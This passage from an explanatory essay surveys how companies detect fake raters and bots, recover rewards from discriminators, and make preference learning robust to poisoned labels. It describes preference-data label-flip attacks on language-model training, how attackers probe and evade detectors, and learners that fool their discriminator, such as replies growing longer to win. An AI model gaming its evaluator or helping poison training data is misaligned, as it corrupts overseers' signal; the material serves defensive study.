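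Randomising over several detectors avoids the problem. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study a learner that updates its model repeatedly and then picks at random among all the versions it has produced. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, however abruptly people respond, as long as the learner's average regret (its extra error compared with the best single model in hindsight) shrinks towards zero. They also extend the result to attackers who respond to the whole history of models.

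For many simple detectors, retraining on all the data collected so far has this property, while retraining on only the latest batch may not. In the constant-pace example, averaging all past batches gives estimates of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. This suggests that a company should keep old fakes in its training data even after attackers stop using them.

Stability means only that no single replacement would have done better on the same data. The detector may still miss many fakes. In the example, it ends up giving roughly even odds that the next fake will answer at a constant pace, which does not help to find it.

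### Training against a simulated attacker

A company can build its own attacker instead of waiting for real ones. In adversarial training, its own generator and its detector train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network. The company knows which records its generator made. If it retrained on its detector's past verdicts instead, every fake it had missed would go into the training data labelled as genuine. (A discriminator trained this way can also supply rewards to a learner, but here it only screens data.)

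Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, ran such a contest on Twitter data. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrote the posts of known bot accounts, and a detector classified the accounts from their posts, profiles and connections. The detector was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1, with people as the class to find. Over four rounds, its F1 against the current bot fell from 0.851 to 0.550, with almost no change in the last round. Later detectors did better than earlier ones when averaged over all versions of the bot, so the detector was improving, but more slowly than the bot.

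Kong and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the bot does best by behaving exactly as people do. But their bot's only goal was to seem human, whereas an attacker might also want to promote a painkiller.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives its simulated attackers a goal. It uses archives of 20 state-linked propaganda campaigns on Twitter. Existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they had trained on but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one, even though nobody in the archives was responding to those detectors.

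The simulated agents chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a separate model wrote the text. Some agents tried to evade detection, some to attract engagement, and some to do both. Tian and Rizoiu ran ten contests between agents and detectors, ranked the resulting agents by how hard they were to catch, and trained a new detector on them from easiest to hardest. The new detector missed 65% fewer adaptive agents than a detector trained only on the archives, with a similar rate of false alarms. On state actors absent from its training data, its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the archive-trained detector.

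Agents that sought engagement became easier to catch, because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting already known from archived campaigns. But agents that had learned to attract engagement before the contest kept their lead in engagement after they learned to evade detection. An attacker's goal therefore conflicts somewhat with avoiding detection, but a defender can't rely on this conflict to expose every fake.

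The main weakness of adversarial training is that it prepares the detector only for moves the simulated attacker can make. Tian and Rizoiu's agents could vary three things about a post, but a real operator can vary many more. Choudhary and colleagues' tests had the same limitation, since none of their disguises replaced the automation software. The company also ends up with a well-trained generator of fakes, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

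### Making evasion more expensive

The defender can also choose signals that are expensive to fake, and the cost per account matters most. Suppose a convincing typing generator takes $5,000 to develop. Spread over 50 accounts, that is $100 each, but over 5,000 accounts it is only $1. A signal that the attacker must produce again for every account, such as a year of consistent work, doesn't get cheaper with scale in the same way. But attackers can buy that history if people sell old accounts, and AlgorithmWatch found people trying to. Relying on a long history also counts against honest newcomers, so the company would learn mainly from people who have been rating for a long time.

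An attacker often has the least freedom to change the part of a fake that does the damage. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that is useless to the spammer without its link to malicious software. The equivalent for the painkiller program is its choice of brand. Unlike a link to malware, though, that choice can be innocent, because some honest raters make it too.

Keeping the detector secret makes attacks harder only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that details of a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, presents efficient methods for doing this with linear classifiers, which score behaviour by a weighted sum of features, and demonstrates them on spam filtering.

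Rotating the questions makes leaked information outdated, but the company has to collect new human answers for each set. At the £1.35 per person that Dgani and colleagues paid, 200 people would cost £270 before fees. The attacker can also start collecting answers as soon as the questions appear, so the company needs to replace each set before the attacker can gather and use enough of them.

Random checks work best against accounts that an attacker wants to keep. Suppose a company thoroughly checks one submission in five, chosen at random, and catches every fake it checks. A fake account then has an 80% chance of surviving one submission but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. Because attackers can't predict when a check will come, they also take a greater risk if they have a person pass an entry test and a program do the rest of the work.

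Honest raters also become more likely to be flagged as they submit more. If the check wrongly flags 1% of the people it examines, and its errors are independent, about 2% of honest raters will have been flagged after ten submissions. Random checks also do little to stop an attacker who uses each account once. An attacker who wants 50 successful fakes will need 63 accounts on average.

Finally, the company can delay its response to the fakes it detects. If it rejects them immediately, an attacker can change one feature at a time, see which accounts stay open, and work out what the detector measures. If it removes accounts in monthly batches, the attacker has to wait up to a month for the result of each change. In the meantime, the company can accept suspicious work but leave it out of the training data.

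Delay also gives the detector more evidence. Tian and Rizoiu's detector can flag an account, pass it or wait for another post, with a small penalty for each wait because a campaign can reach more people in the meantime. A company that waits keeps paying for fake work. An honest rater wrongly flagged may spend weeks on answers that nobody will use, without knowing there is anything to appeal. Delay is harder for a public leaderboard, which would have to keep recent votes out of the ranking until it had checked them.

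## How telling people from imitations can teach a system about values

To tell people from imitations, a detector has to learn which behaviour is typical of people. What people do depends partly on what they want, so a detector's score can contain information about their preferences. In a simple case, anyone who knows how the generator behaves can convert the score into the kind of reward that a preference model estimates.

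### From a detector's score to a reward

Suppose a company trains a discriminator on equal numbers of genuine choices and choices made by its own generator. Let p(x) be the probability that a person chooses x and q(x) the probability that the generator does. The discriminator's output D(x) is its estimate of the probability that the choice came from a person. Training maximises the same sum as for the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, and each x contributes

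p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to that sum. The best value of D is the one at which p/D equals q/(1 − D), which gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p/q, so

log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))) = log p(x) − log q(x)

This is the likelihood ratio from the section on detectors, inverted and put on a logarithmic scale.

The last step needs an assumption about people. If they choose in proportion to exp(reward), as preference models usually assume, then log p(x) equals the reward r(x) minus a number that is the same for every option. Therefore

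r(x) = log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))) + log q(x) + constant

Suppose people choose between three replies, and the generator picks among them at random.

| Reply | People choose it | Generator chooses it | D | log(D/(1 − D)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.474 | −0.105 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.231 | −1.204 |

The gap between A and B in the last column is 0.693, or ln 2, because people choose A twice as often as B. The gap between B and C is 1.099, or ln 3, because they choose B three times as often as C. These are also the gaps in reward, because the generator is equally likely to produce each reply and log q therefore adds the same amount to all three.

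The correction matters a lot when the generator is less even. If the generator picks A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, D becomes 0.43 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for C. People like A best, but the detector rates it as the least human choice because the generator overuses it. Adding log q restores the original gaps. A company can do this for its own generator because it can calculate that generator's probabilities, but it usually can't do so for an attacker's.

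Another difficulty arises if the generator keeps improving. Once it chooses A, B and C with the same probabilities as people, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the discriminator's output D is one half for every reply and its log-odds are zero. The information about people's preferences is then entirely in the generator's probabilities, q, so a company that kept only the discriminator would lose it.

The solution is to give the reward its own term inside the discriminator. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this design to Finn and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016:

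D(x) = (exp(r(x))/Z) / (exp(r(x))/Z + q(x))

Z is the number that makes the probabilities exp(r(x))/Z add up to 1. The company takes q from the generator, and training adjusts only r. When the generator matches people perfectly, D is still one half everywhere, but this now requires exp(r(x))/Z to equal 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward term therefore keeps its gaps of ln 2 and ln 3 even when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sources.

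### Imitating a demonstrator

Researchers first used these ideas to learn from demonstrations of multi-step tasks. The simplest way to imitate a demonstrator is to predict their next action from the current situation. This tends to need a lot of data, because a small mistake can put the learner in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it makes further mistakes.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced prediction with a contest between a learner and a discriminator. Their method repeats three steps:

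1. The learner acts according to its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the program records each situation and action.
2. The program adjusts the discriminator so that it separates these records from the demonstrator's more accurately.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly, rewarding actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

If D is the probability that a record came from the demonstrator, the reward in the third step is −log(1 − D). An action with a D of 0.1 gets a reward of about 0.1, and one with a D of 0.9 gets about 2.3. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so the learner benefits from returning to situations that the demonstrator usually encounters.

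Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a human-like figure walk. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the human-like figure, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while predicting the demonstrator's next action never got above 60%. Prediction needed less data on one task, reaching for a target. The method also required a lot of practice, about as much as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward.

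This method produces a policy but no reusable reward. Ho and Ermon intended this, since they asked why anyone who only wants imitation should learn a reward first. But a policy records what the demonstrator did, and a company that wants to know what people value may need to apply that knowledge in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

### Recovering a reward that can be reused

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine adapted the contest to recover a reward. They applied the separate reward term to single steps because estimates from whole demonstrations were too noisy. They also had to deal with ambiguity, since many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations.

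Suppose a person always walks to the kitchen through the left-hand door. One reward function rewards being in the kitchen, and another also rewards approaching the left-hand door. Either could explain this route, but if someone locks that door, only the first reliably leads a robot to use the right-hand door.

In general, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, Φ gives each situation any number at all, and γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. The additions cancel along a path, because whatever the learner gains on entering a situation it gives back on leaving. The demonstrations therefore can't rule out any such addition, even though it may lead to bad behaviour once the environment changes.

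Fu and colleagues give the addition its own place in the discriminator. If π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, then

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb the addition. Training alternates as before. The learner acts, the discriminator trains on its actions and the demonstrator's, and the learner then improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This equals f − log π(a|s), so the learner gets less reward for actions it already takes often. At the end, the company keeps g and can discard the rest.

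In theory, g equals the true reward plus a constant, but only under demanding conditions. The true reward must depend only on the situation, not the action. Each action must lead to a predictable next situation, and the environment must link situations in a way that lets the method separate the two parts of f. The demonstrator must act optimally, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely, and training must reach its ideal end point. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also ties the result to rewards that depend only on the situation.

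In small random environments with 16 situations and four actions, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward. On larger control tasks, their method imitated about as well as Ho and Ermon's, and did far better when the test environment differed from the training environment. The demonstrators in both studies were programs that other training methods had optimised on the true reward, so they nearly met the assumption that demonstrators behave optimally, but people may not meet it.

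Choosing between chatbot replies is simpler in that it involves only one step, so the additions reduce to a constant for each question. Whether the method recovers what raters want then depends mainly on whether they choose each reply with probability proportional to exp(reward).

### Applications to language models

Several groups have recently used discriminators to train language models on examples of good answers, without collecting preference comparisons. The results are promising, but most of the examples come from other AI models, and the studies measure the quality of answers more than the values behind them.

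In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model as both a writer, which answers questions, and a critic, which compares each answer with an expert's. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, and the writer is rewarded when the critic picks the wrong one. Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that judged one answer at a time, but as the writer approached the expert's level, the critic's verdicts approached random guessing and training became unstable. They therefore showed the critic both answers and let it declare a tie.

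| Task | Best result without an answer checker | The critic method | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to an expert's, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.9% | 25.0% | not applicable |

The first two rows give the share of correct answers. On the puzzles, the critic's signal was nearly as useful as that of a program that checks answers. The poetry result is closest to learning a preference, since poems have no correct answer. But GPT-5 judged the poems, so the result reflects its judgments, which may not match those of human readers.

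Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator to eight numbers for each reply, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is log D. Despite the title's reference to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, with separate replies for adults and for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, so a feature could have more weight for one audience than for the other.

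The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to copy the demonstrations. Another AI model preferred the result to the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Further training with the discriminator's reward raised this to 85.8%. With a second model, the figure rose from 50.1% to 61.8%, but simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without the discriminator's learned weighting of the features, reached 75.9%.

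The restriction also made one failure easy to diagnose. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the learner's replies grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator gave longer replies higher scores, so training pushed the learner to write longer ones. By the end, the AUC was 0.076, meaning the discriminator nearly always rated the learner's replies as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrator's own. Retraining the discriminator alongside the learner kept replies at about 648 tokens. The preference rate was 85.8% with retraining and 58.1% without.

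### Do harder fakes force a detector to learn values?

These results suggest an appealing argument that better fakes can help a detector learn more about human values. The detector first uses easy clues such as length, but these disappear as the fakes improve. On this view, it can eventually recognise people only by understanding what they care about.

The mathematics supports only part of this argument. Split each record into the choice c and everything else about it, t, such as typing rhythm or wording. The ideal detector's log-odds then have two parts:

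log(p(c)/q(c)) + log(p(t|c)/q(t|c))

The first part compares what people and the generator choose. The second compares how they behave when making the same choice. If a generator picks replies with the same probabilities as people but clicks at a constant pace, the first part is zero for every reply. The detector might still catch every fake from the pace of the clicks, but its score would contain no information about which replies people prefer.

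Making the fakes harder to detect can therefore help or hurt, depending on which part of the imitation improves. If the generator learns to imitate human timing but its choices stay wrong, the detector has to rely more on the choices. If it learns to choose as people do but its timing stays wrong, the score loses information about preferences. If it learned both, the detector would have nothing left to learn, except whatever the company had kept in a separate reward term.

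Training a detector also doesn't favour meaningful differences over trivial ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. The detectors in the previous section that identified browser agents perfectly similarly relied on a quirk of the automation software.

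Taylor and colleagues raise the same concern about imitation. They consider a system that answers questions as a particular person would, and ask whether there is a measurable goal on which better imitation always scores higher. One candidate is to fool a second system that tries to recognise the person's answers. This could fail if the second system can judge grammar but not content, because the first would then learn to write grammatical answers but not correct ones. They also suspect that imitating an engineer might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and so be harder than doing the engineering.

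Even a detector that understands content may not learn values. Dgani and colleagues' cognitive-bias test recognises people by their patterns of judgement, which reveal little about what they want.

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A detector trained to separate an expert's reasoning from a model's tends to learn the expert's style, so they changed the training examples in two ways. Whenever the model reached the same final answer as the expert, they labelled its reasoning as expert, so that both styles appeared under that label. They also made fakes by introducing errors into the expert's own text, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which kept the style but spoiled the reasoning.

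They tested these changes with a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems whose worked solutions came from people.

| How the researchers sorted the examples | Correlation between reward and correctness | Accuracy of the model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against model | 0.18 | 31% |
| Matching answers moved to the expert's side | 0.47 | 56% |
| Matching answers moved, and errors added to expert text | 0.54 | 56–58% |

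The first change helped most. Adding errors hardly changed the trained model's accuracy, but it made the reward better at picking the best of 16 answers. With altered plus and minus signs, choosing by reward improved accuracy by 18 points over a random pick, compared with 8 points without added errors. The fully corrupted setting also reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

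So better-chosen fakes can shift a detector from style towards substance. But the substance here was correct arithmetic, which can be roughly checked by looking at the final answer. After the first change, the detector was also no longer separating the expert from the model. Fanconi and colleagues had instead sorted the examples by what they wanted it to learn. A company that wanted to teach values the same way would need some independent sign, other than a matching final answer, that two replies express the same values.

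The larger tests also show why a drop in the discriminator's accuracy is an unreliable sign of success. Accuracy falls towards 50% when the model becomes as good as the expert, but it can also fall because the model has learned to fool the discriminator. Fanconi and colleagues treat the drop as meaningful only if the model's accuracy on new questions rises at the same time. There is usually no comparable score for values.

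### A person who tries to look like the machine

Another way to remove trivial differences is to have the person remove them. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes doing this through a three-player game. Hugh is a person, Arthur is an AI system in training, and Eva, another AI system, is the discriminator. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur earns a reward when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's. Hugh tries to make his work look like Arthur's, but he must always complete the task properly.

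Suppose the task is to write a clear explanation of a medicine's side effects. At first, Eva might recognise Hugh by his spelling mistakes or jokes. Hugh can drop both without making the explanation worse, but he still has to be accurate. If Arthur's explanations are still inaccurate, accuracy becomes one of the few clues Eva has left, and Arthur's reward comes to depend on it. In an ordinary contest, Arthur would have had to learn the spelling mistakes and jokes as well.

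The game can teach Arthur only what both players can do in a similar way. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities. In his example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Both can move, but how they move reveals who they are, so the game can't teach Arthur to move. The scheme also assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, and that Hugh can find out what she is looking for, perhaps because her training includes explaining her judgements.

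In Christiano's version for everyday use, Arthur usually acts without a person taking part. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, the program pauses before carrying out the action. Hugh then produces his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. Since Arthur can't predict when this will happen, its training favours actions that would always pass the test.

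The scheme's main attraction is safety. Arthur's training doesn't reward it for results in the world, so it has less incentive to find harmful shortcuts to them. The training also discourages any catastrophic action that would reveal Arthur as the imitation. But the scheme teaches Arthur to do particular tasks acceptably without producing an explicit statement of what Hugh values. Christiano presents it as a proposal with many open problems, including how to keep Eva and Arthur roughly equal in ability.

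### Mistakes and preferences

Even if all these problems were solved and a detector's score yielded p(x), the exact probability of every human choice, we still would not know what people want. The conversion to a reward assumed that people choose in proportion to exp(β × reward), with β equal to 1. If β were −1 and every reward had the opposite sign, the product would be the same, and so would the probability of every choice. The same behaviour could therefore come from people who usually pick what they like, or from people with the opposite preferences who usually pick what they dislike.

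Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

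That planner is absurd, so it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. They construct three explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the most rewarding action.
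- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the least rewarding action.

Each of these explanations needs only slightly more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation, in which the person has ordinary goals and particular weaknesses, needs more code. An explanation with the opposite goals and the opposite planning is about as simple as the sensible one. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, so the researchers call them semi-formal.

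Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines the strong version of the claim about harder fakes. Better fakes could at most make a detector's model of human behaviour more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that do not come from the observations.

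Researchers have several ways to supply such assumptions. Evans and colleagues specified particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and then estimated people's biases and preferences together. Others treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited mental effort, so that a shortcut in reasoning no longer counts as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They find it more promising that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of the necessary assumptions.

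Ordinary preference learning can still be useful despite this result, because every preference model described so far already assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer, which is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. The assumption is weakest where people consistently make the same mistake. If most raters miss a wrong dose in a reply about painkillers, their choices look the same as those of people who want the wrong dose.

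Stuart Armstrong suggested a different source of evidence in the blog post *Using lying to detect human values*. People can often tell when someone claims a value they plainly don't hold. In Armstrong's view, people interpret others using a model of their own values, so lying about values feels like lying about facts and produces similar signs. Armstrong proposes training an AI system to recognise lies about facts, where researchers can check the truth, and then applying it to a large collection of statements about morals and preferences. Statements that it doesn't flag as lies would be evidence of what people value.

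In this case, the fakes are people's own insincere statements, and spotting them would bear directly on values. Armstrong acknowledges the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. A commenter on the post raised the more serious problem that many people sincerely believe they hold values that their conduct contradicts, so a lie detector would pass them. It could screen out a rater who praises a brand for money, but not one who is wrong about their own motives. Another commenter pointed out that a system would learn very little from a sincere "I value animals", and much more from learning that someone values animals more than economic growth.

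### Fakes that differ only in the values they express

The claim is strongest when genuine and fake records differ only in the judgement they express. The second part of the split formula is then zero, so the detector's score comes entirely from what people choose.

A company can produce such fakes by copying its genuine comparisons and reversing each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Among the genuine records, 60% say that A is better, and among the reversed copies, 40% do. For a record that favours A, the ideal detector gives

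D = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6

Its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which equals the gap in Bradley-Terry scores from the first section. The same holds for any split. Fitting an ordinary preference model to comparisons is therefore mathematically the same as training a detector to tell people's choices from their opposites, so in this case the detector learns about values as directly as the preference model does.

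The example also suggests a way to notice when a detector has learned something other than people's preferences. People disagree, so a detector that relies only on their judgements cannot be very accurate on close questions. If every pair splits 60 to 40, the best possible AUC for single choices is 0.6. A detector that reached 0.99 on such data would have to be using some other clue.

For longer records, such as written critiques, reversing the answer is not enough, because the text would no longer match it. The company could instead pay the same raters to repeat the task as if they held a different view, such as that a reply should always recommend the most expensive medicine. Their typing speed, vocabulary and typical mistakes would stay much the same. But acting may leave its own traces, such as slower answers or exaggerated wording, and a detector could learn those instead. The company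 could look for these traces by also having raters act out views they really hold.

A detector can also learn something from a real attacker's fakes, but only about the attacker's target. A detector trained on the painkiller program's records would learn that people choose the brand less often than the program does. It would learn almost nothing about what people want on other subjects, because the program's choices there match people's choices.

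Someone also has to decide which differences count as differences in values, and the detector cannot check that decision. For example, if most raters fail to notice a wrong dose, most of the reversed copies favour the correct dose, yet the company has labelled all the copies fake.

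## Learning methods that tolerate undetected fakes

Some fakes will pass any detector, so a company also needs a way of fitting the preference model that limits the damage they do. Suppose 54% of the recorded choices favour reply A, and the company knows only that at most 10% of the choices are fake. If 10% are fake, A's share of the genuine choices could be anywhere from 49%, if every fake favours A, to 60%, if every fake favours B. The records look the same in both cases, so no fitting method can determine which reply most people prefer without a further assumption.

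One option is to discard the 10% of choices that fit the model worst. In this example those are votes for B, and removing them leaves 54 votes to 36, or 60% for A. That estimate is exactly right if the fakes favoured B. If there were no fakes, it exaggerates A's narrow majority, and if the fakes favoured A, it increases the error they caused. Most robust methods carry a similar risk, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the fakes.

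### A few bad comparisons

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that only a small part of the data is bad. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own error term δ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)))

A large δ lets the model treat a strange choice as a mistake instead of changing the scores to fit it. To stop the model from explaining everything away, training adds a penalty of λ times the total size of the error terms, with λ between 0 and 1. For given scores, the best error term is

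δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0)

If λ is 0.6, the error term stays at zero unless the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 40%, in which case it rises just enough to bring the probability up to 40%. A choice with a probability of 5% would normally pull on the scores with a strength of 0.95, but the error term reduces this to 0.6. R3M therefore reduces the influence of surprising records without removing it, and a large number of them can still move the scores.

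It also does nothing about fakes that aren't surprising. In an earlier example, 20 fake votes turned a 60-40 lead for A into a 48-52 deficit. A model fitted to those votes gives every recorded choice a probability of 48% or 52%. Both are above 40%, so all the error terms stay at zero and the learner wrongly ranks B above A.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared error in the score gaps. If s of the n comparisons are bad and the model has m rewards to estimate, the limit is proportional to

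(s + m) / n

when constants are left out. It shrinks towards zero only if the number of bad comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. One hundred bad comparisons in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million would fit that pattern. Four accounts out of 70 would not, because they supply about 6% of the data however much the company collects. The limit is also an average over the whole dataset, so the scores for a rare topic such as back pain could be badly wrong without breaking it.

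The proof gives little evidence about whether the error terms help, because it uses a penalty equivalent to setting λ to 1 in the formula for δ. At that value every error term is zero, so the result also covers ordinary fitting.

The case for R3M is based on experiments with three simulated robot tasks and three kinds of labelling error, each at three rates. R3M did better on average than ordinary fitting in 26 of the 27 settings. But when the researchers reversed the labels on the clearest 25% of comparisons, robots trained with R3M earned only 16–26% of the reward earned by robots trained with the true reward function, compared with 8–21% for ordinary fitting.

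R3M also works with direct preference optimization (DPO). On a public dialogue dataset with no added errors, it raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1%, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. On a summarisation dataset, the rate rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. R3M assigned error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones. Claude 3's judgments differed from the labels on these comparisons more often than from the rest, which suggests that many of the labels were mistakes, but some may have reflected sincere but unusual tastes.

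In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) let an attacker inspect the dataset and then change any records it chooses, up to a fixed fraction ε. The attacker can change both the items compared and the answers. The learner fits the scores, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of records that fit best, and repeats. This applies the discarding rule from the opening example to a whole dataset.

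If the fake share ε is fixed, more data can't reduce the error to zero. For linear models, Mandal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss in performance that depends on ε and on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviour. If the coverage is good in every direction, the limit is nearly proportional to ε, so cutting the fake share to a quarter cuts the limit to about a quarter. Under a weaker coverage condition, the limit is proportional to √ε, so the same cut only halves it.

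### A known number of flips

A company may be able to estimate the largest number of labels that an attacker could have flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) present a defence for this case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It builds on their earlier finding that, in a log-linear model, flipping a comparison's label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift depends on how different the two replies are, not on which one the label favours, so the company can calculate it even from poisoned data.

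Trim-K removes the K comparisons that would cause the largest shifts if their labels were flipped, then runs ordinary DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. Neither version involves working out which labels are fake.

The worst case enters through the guarantee, which holds for every possible set of up to K flips. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K largest shifts, and t the largest shift among the comparisons that remain. The gradient then differs from the one that clean, complete data would give by at most

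(Kt + S)/N + Kt/(N − K)

The first part accounts for the honest information that trimming removes, and the second accounts for the flips that remain after trimming. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and K is 20. The 20 largest shifts are 0.2 each and the rest are 0.05. The lost information can then contribute up to 0.005 and the remaining flips at most about 0.001, for a total of 0.006.

Without any defence, 20 flips could move the gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.004. The formula for Trim-K always gives a limit larger than S/N, so it shows that the damage is bounded but not that trimming reduces it.

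Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far each trained model's reply probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest shifts, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, because a company that knows K removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped.

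A targeted attack from the researchers' earlier work was harder to resist. Trim-K reached 0.118 when combined with a penalty for moving far from the reference model. The penalty alone reached 0.130, so trimming improved the result by only 9%. When the attacker flipped less than about 20% of the labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. An attacker with four of 70 accounts would be well below that level.

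Trimming might also miss the painkiller program's fake comparisons altogether. Two replies about back pain that differ only in the brand they name probably have similar features, so flipping a comparison between them causes a small shift and the comparison stays in the data.

### False answers in small batches

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns from one person by narrowing down a large set of candidate reward functions. In each round, the robot asks about pairs on which the candidates disagree, typically ten, and eliminates every candidate that contradicts the answers. A single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward function.

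Their remedy is to keep candidate reward functions that fail to match some of the answers. If the company expects at most one false answer in a batch of three, it keeps every candidate that matches at least two. The true reward function matches both honest answers, so it is kept whichever answer is false. In general, if at most a fraction γ of the answers in any batch are false and the learner allows that fraction of mismatches, it never discards the true function.

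The condition must hold in every batch, so a low overall rate of fakes does not guarantee it. Suppose fakes make up 4/70 of all answers and arrive at random, and the learner tolerates two false answers in each batch of ten. About 1.7% of batches will contain three or more fakes. Over 100 batches, the chance that at least one eliminates the true function is about 81%. Tolerating three false answers per batch reduces this to about 16%. An attacker who can choose when to answer could break the guarantee with only a handful of fakes by putting them all in one batch.

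Bad candidates can also survive alongside the true function. If the method tolerates three mismatches in ten answers, an attacker who controls three answers can keep a bad candidate in the set if it matches four of the seven honest ones. The robot acts on the average of a sample of the surviving candidates, so the bad ones still influence it.

The method did well in simulation. On a walking task, an ordinary learner's score fell from 444 with no false answers to 277 with 30% false answers, while batch cutting's score fell only from 459 to 417. However, the false answers were random flips, and Xie and colleagues set the tolerance to the true error rate. When they varied the tolerance with 20% of answers false, setting it to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero hurt performance badly. This suggests that a company should set the tolerance too high rather than too low, although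 this means asking more questions.

The method suits one person with stable preferences better than a crowd. It counts any answer that contradicts the true reward function as false, so if people split 60 to 40, 40% of honest answers count as false. The method would have to tolerate those answers in addition to any from an attacker.

### Raters who earn or lose trust

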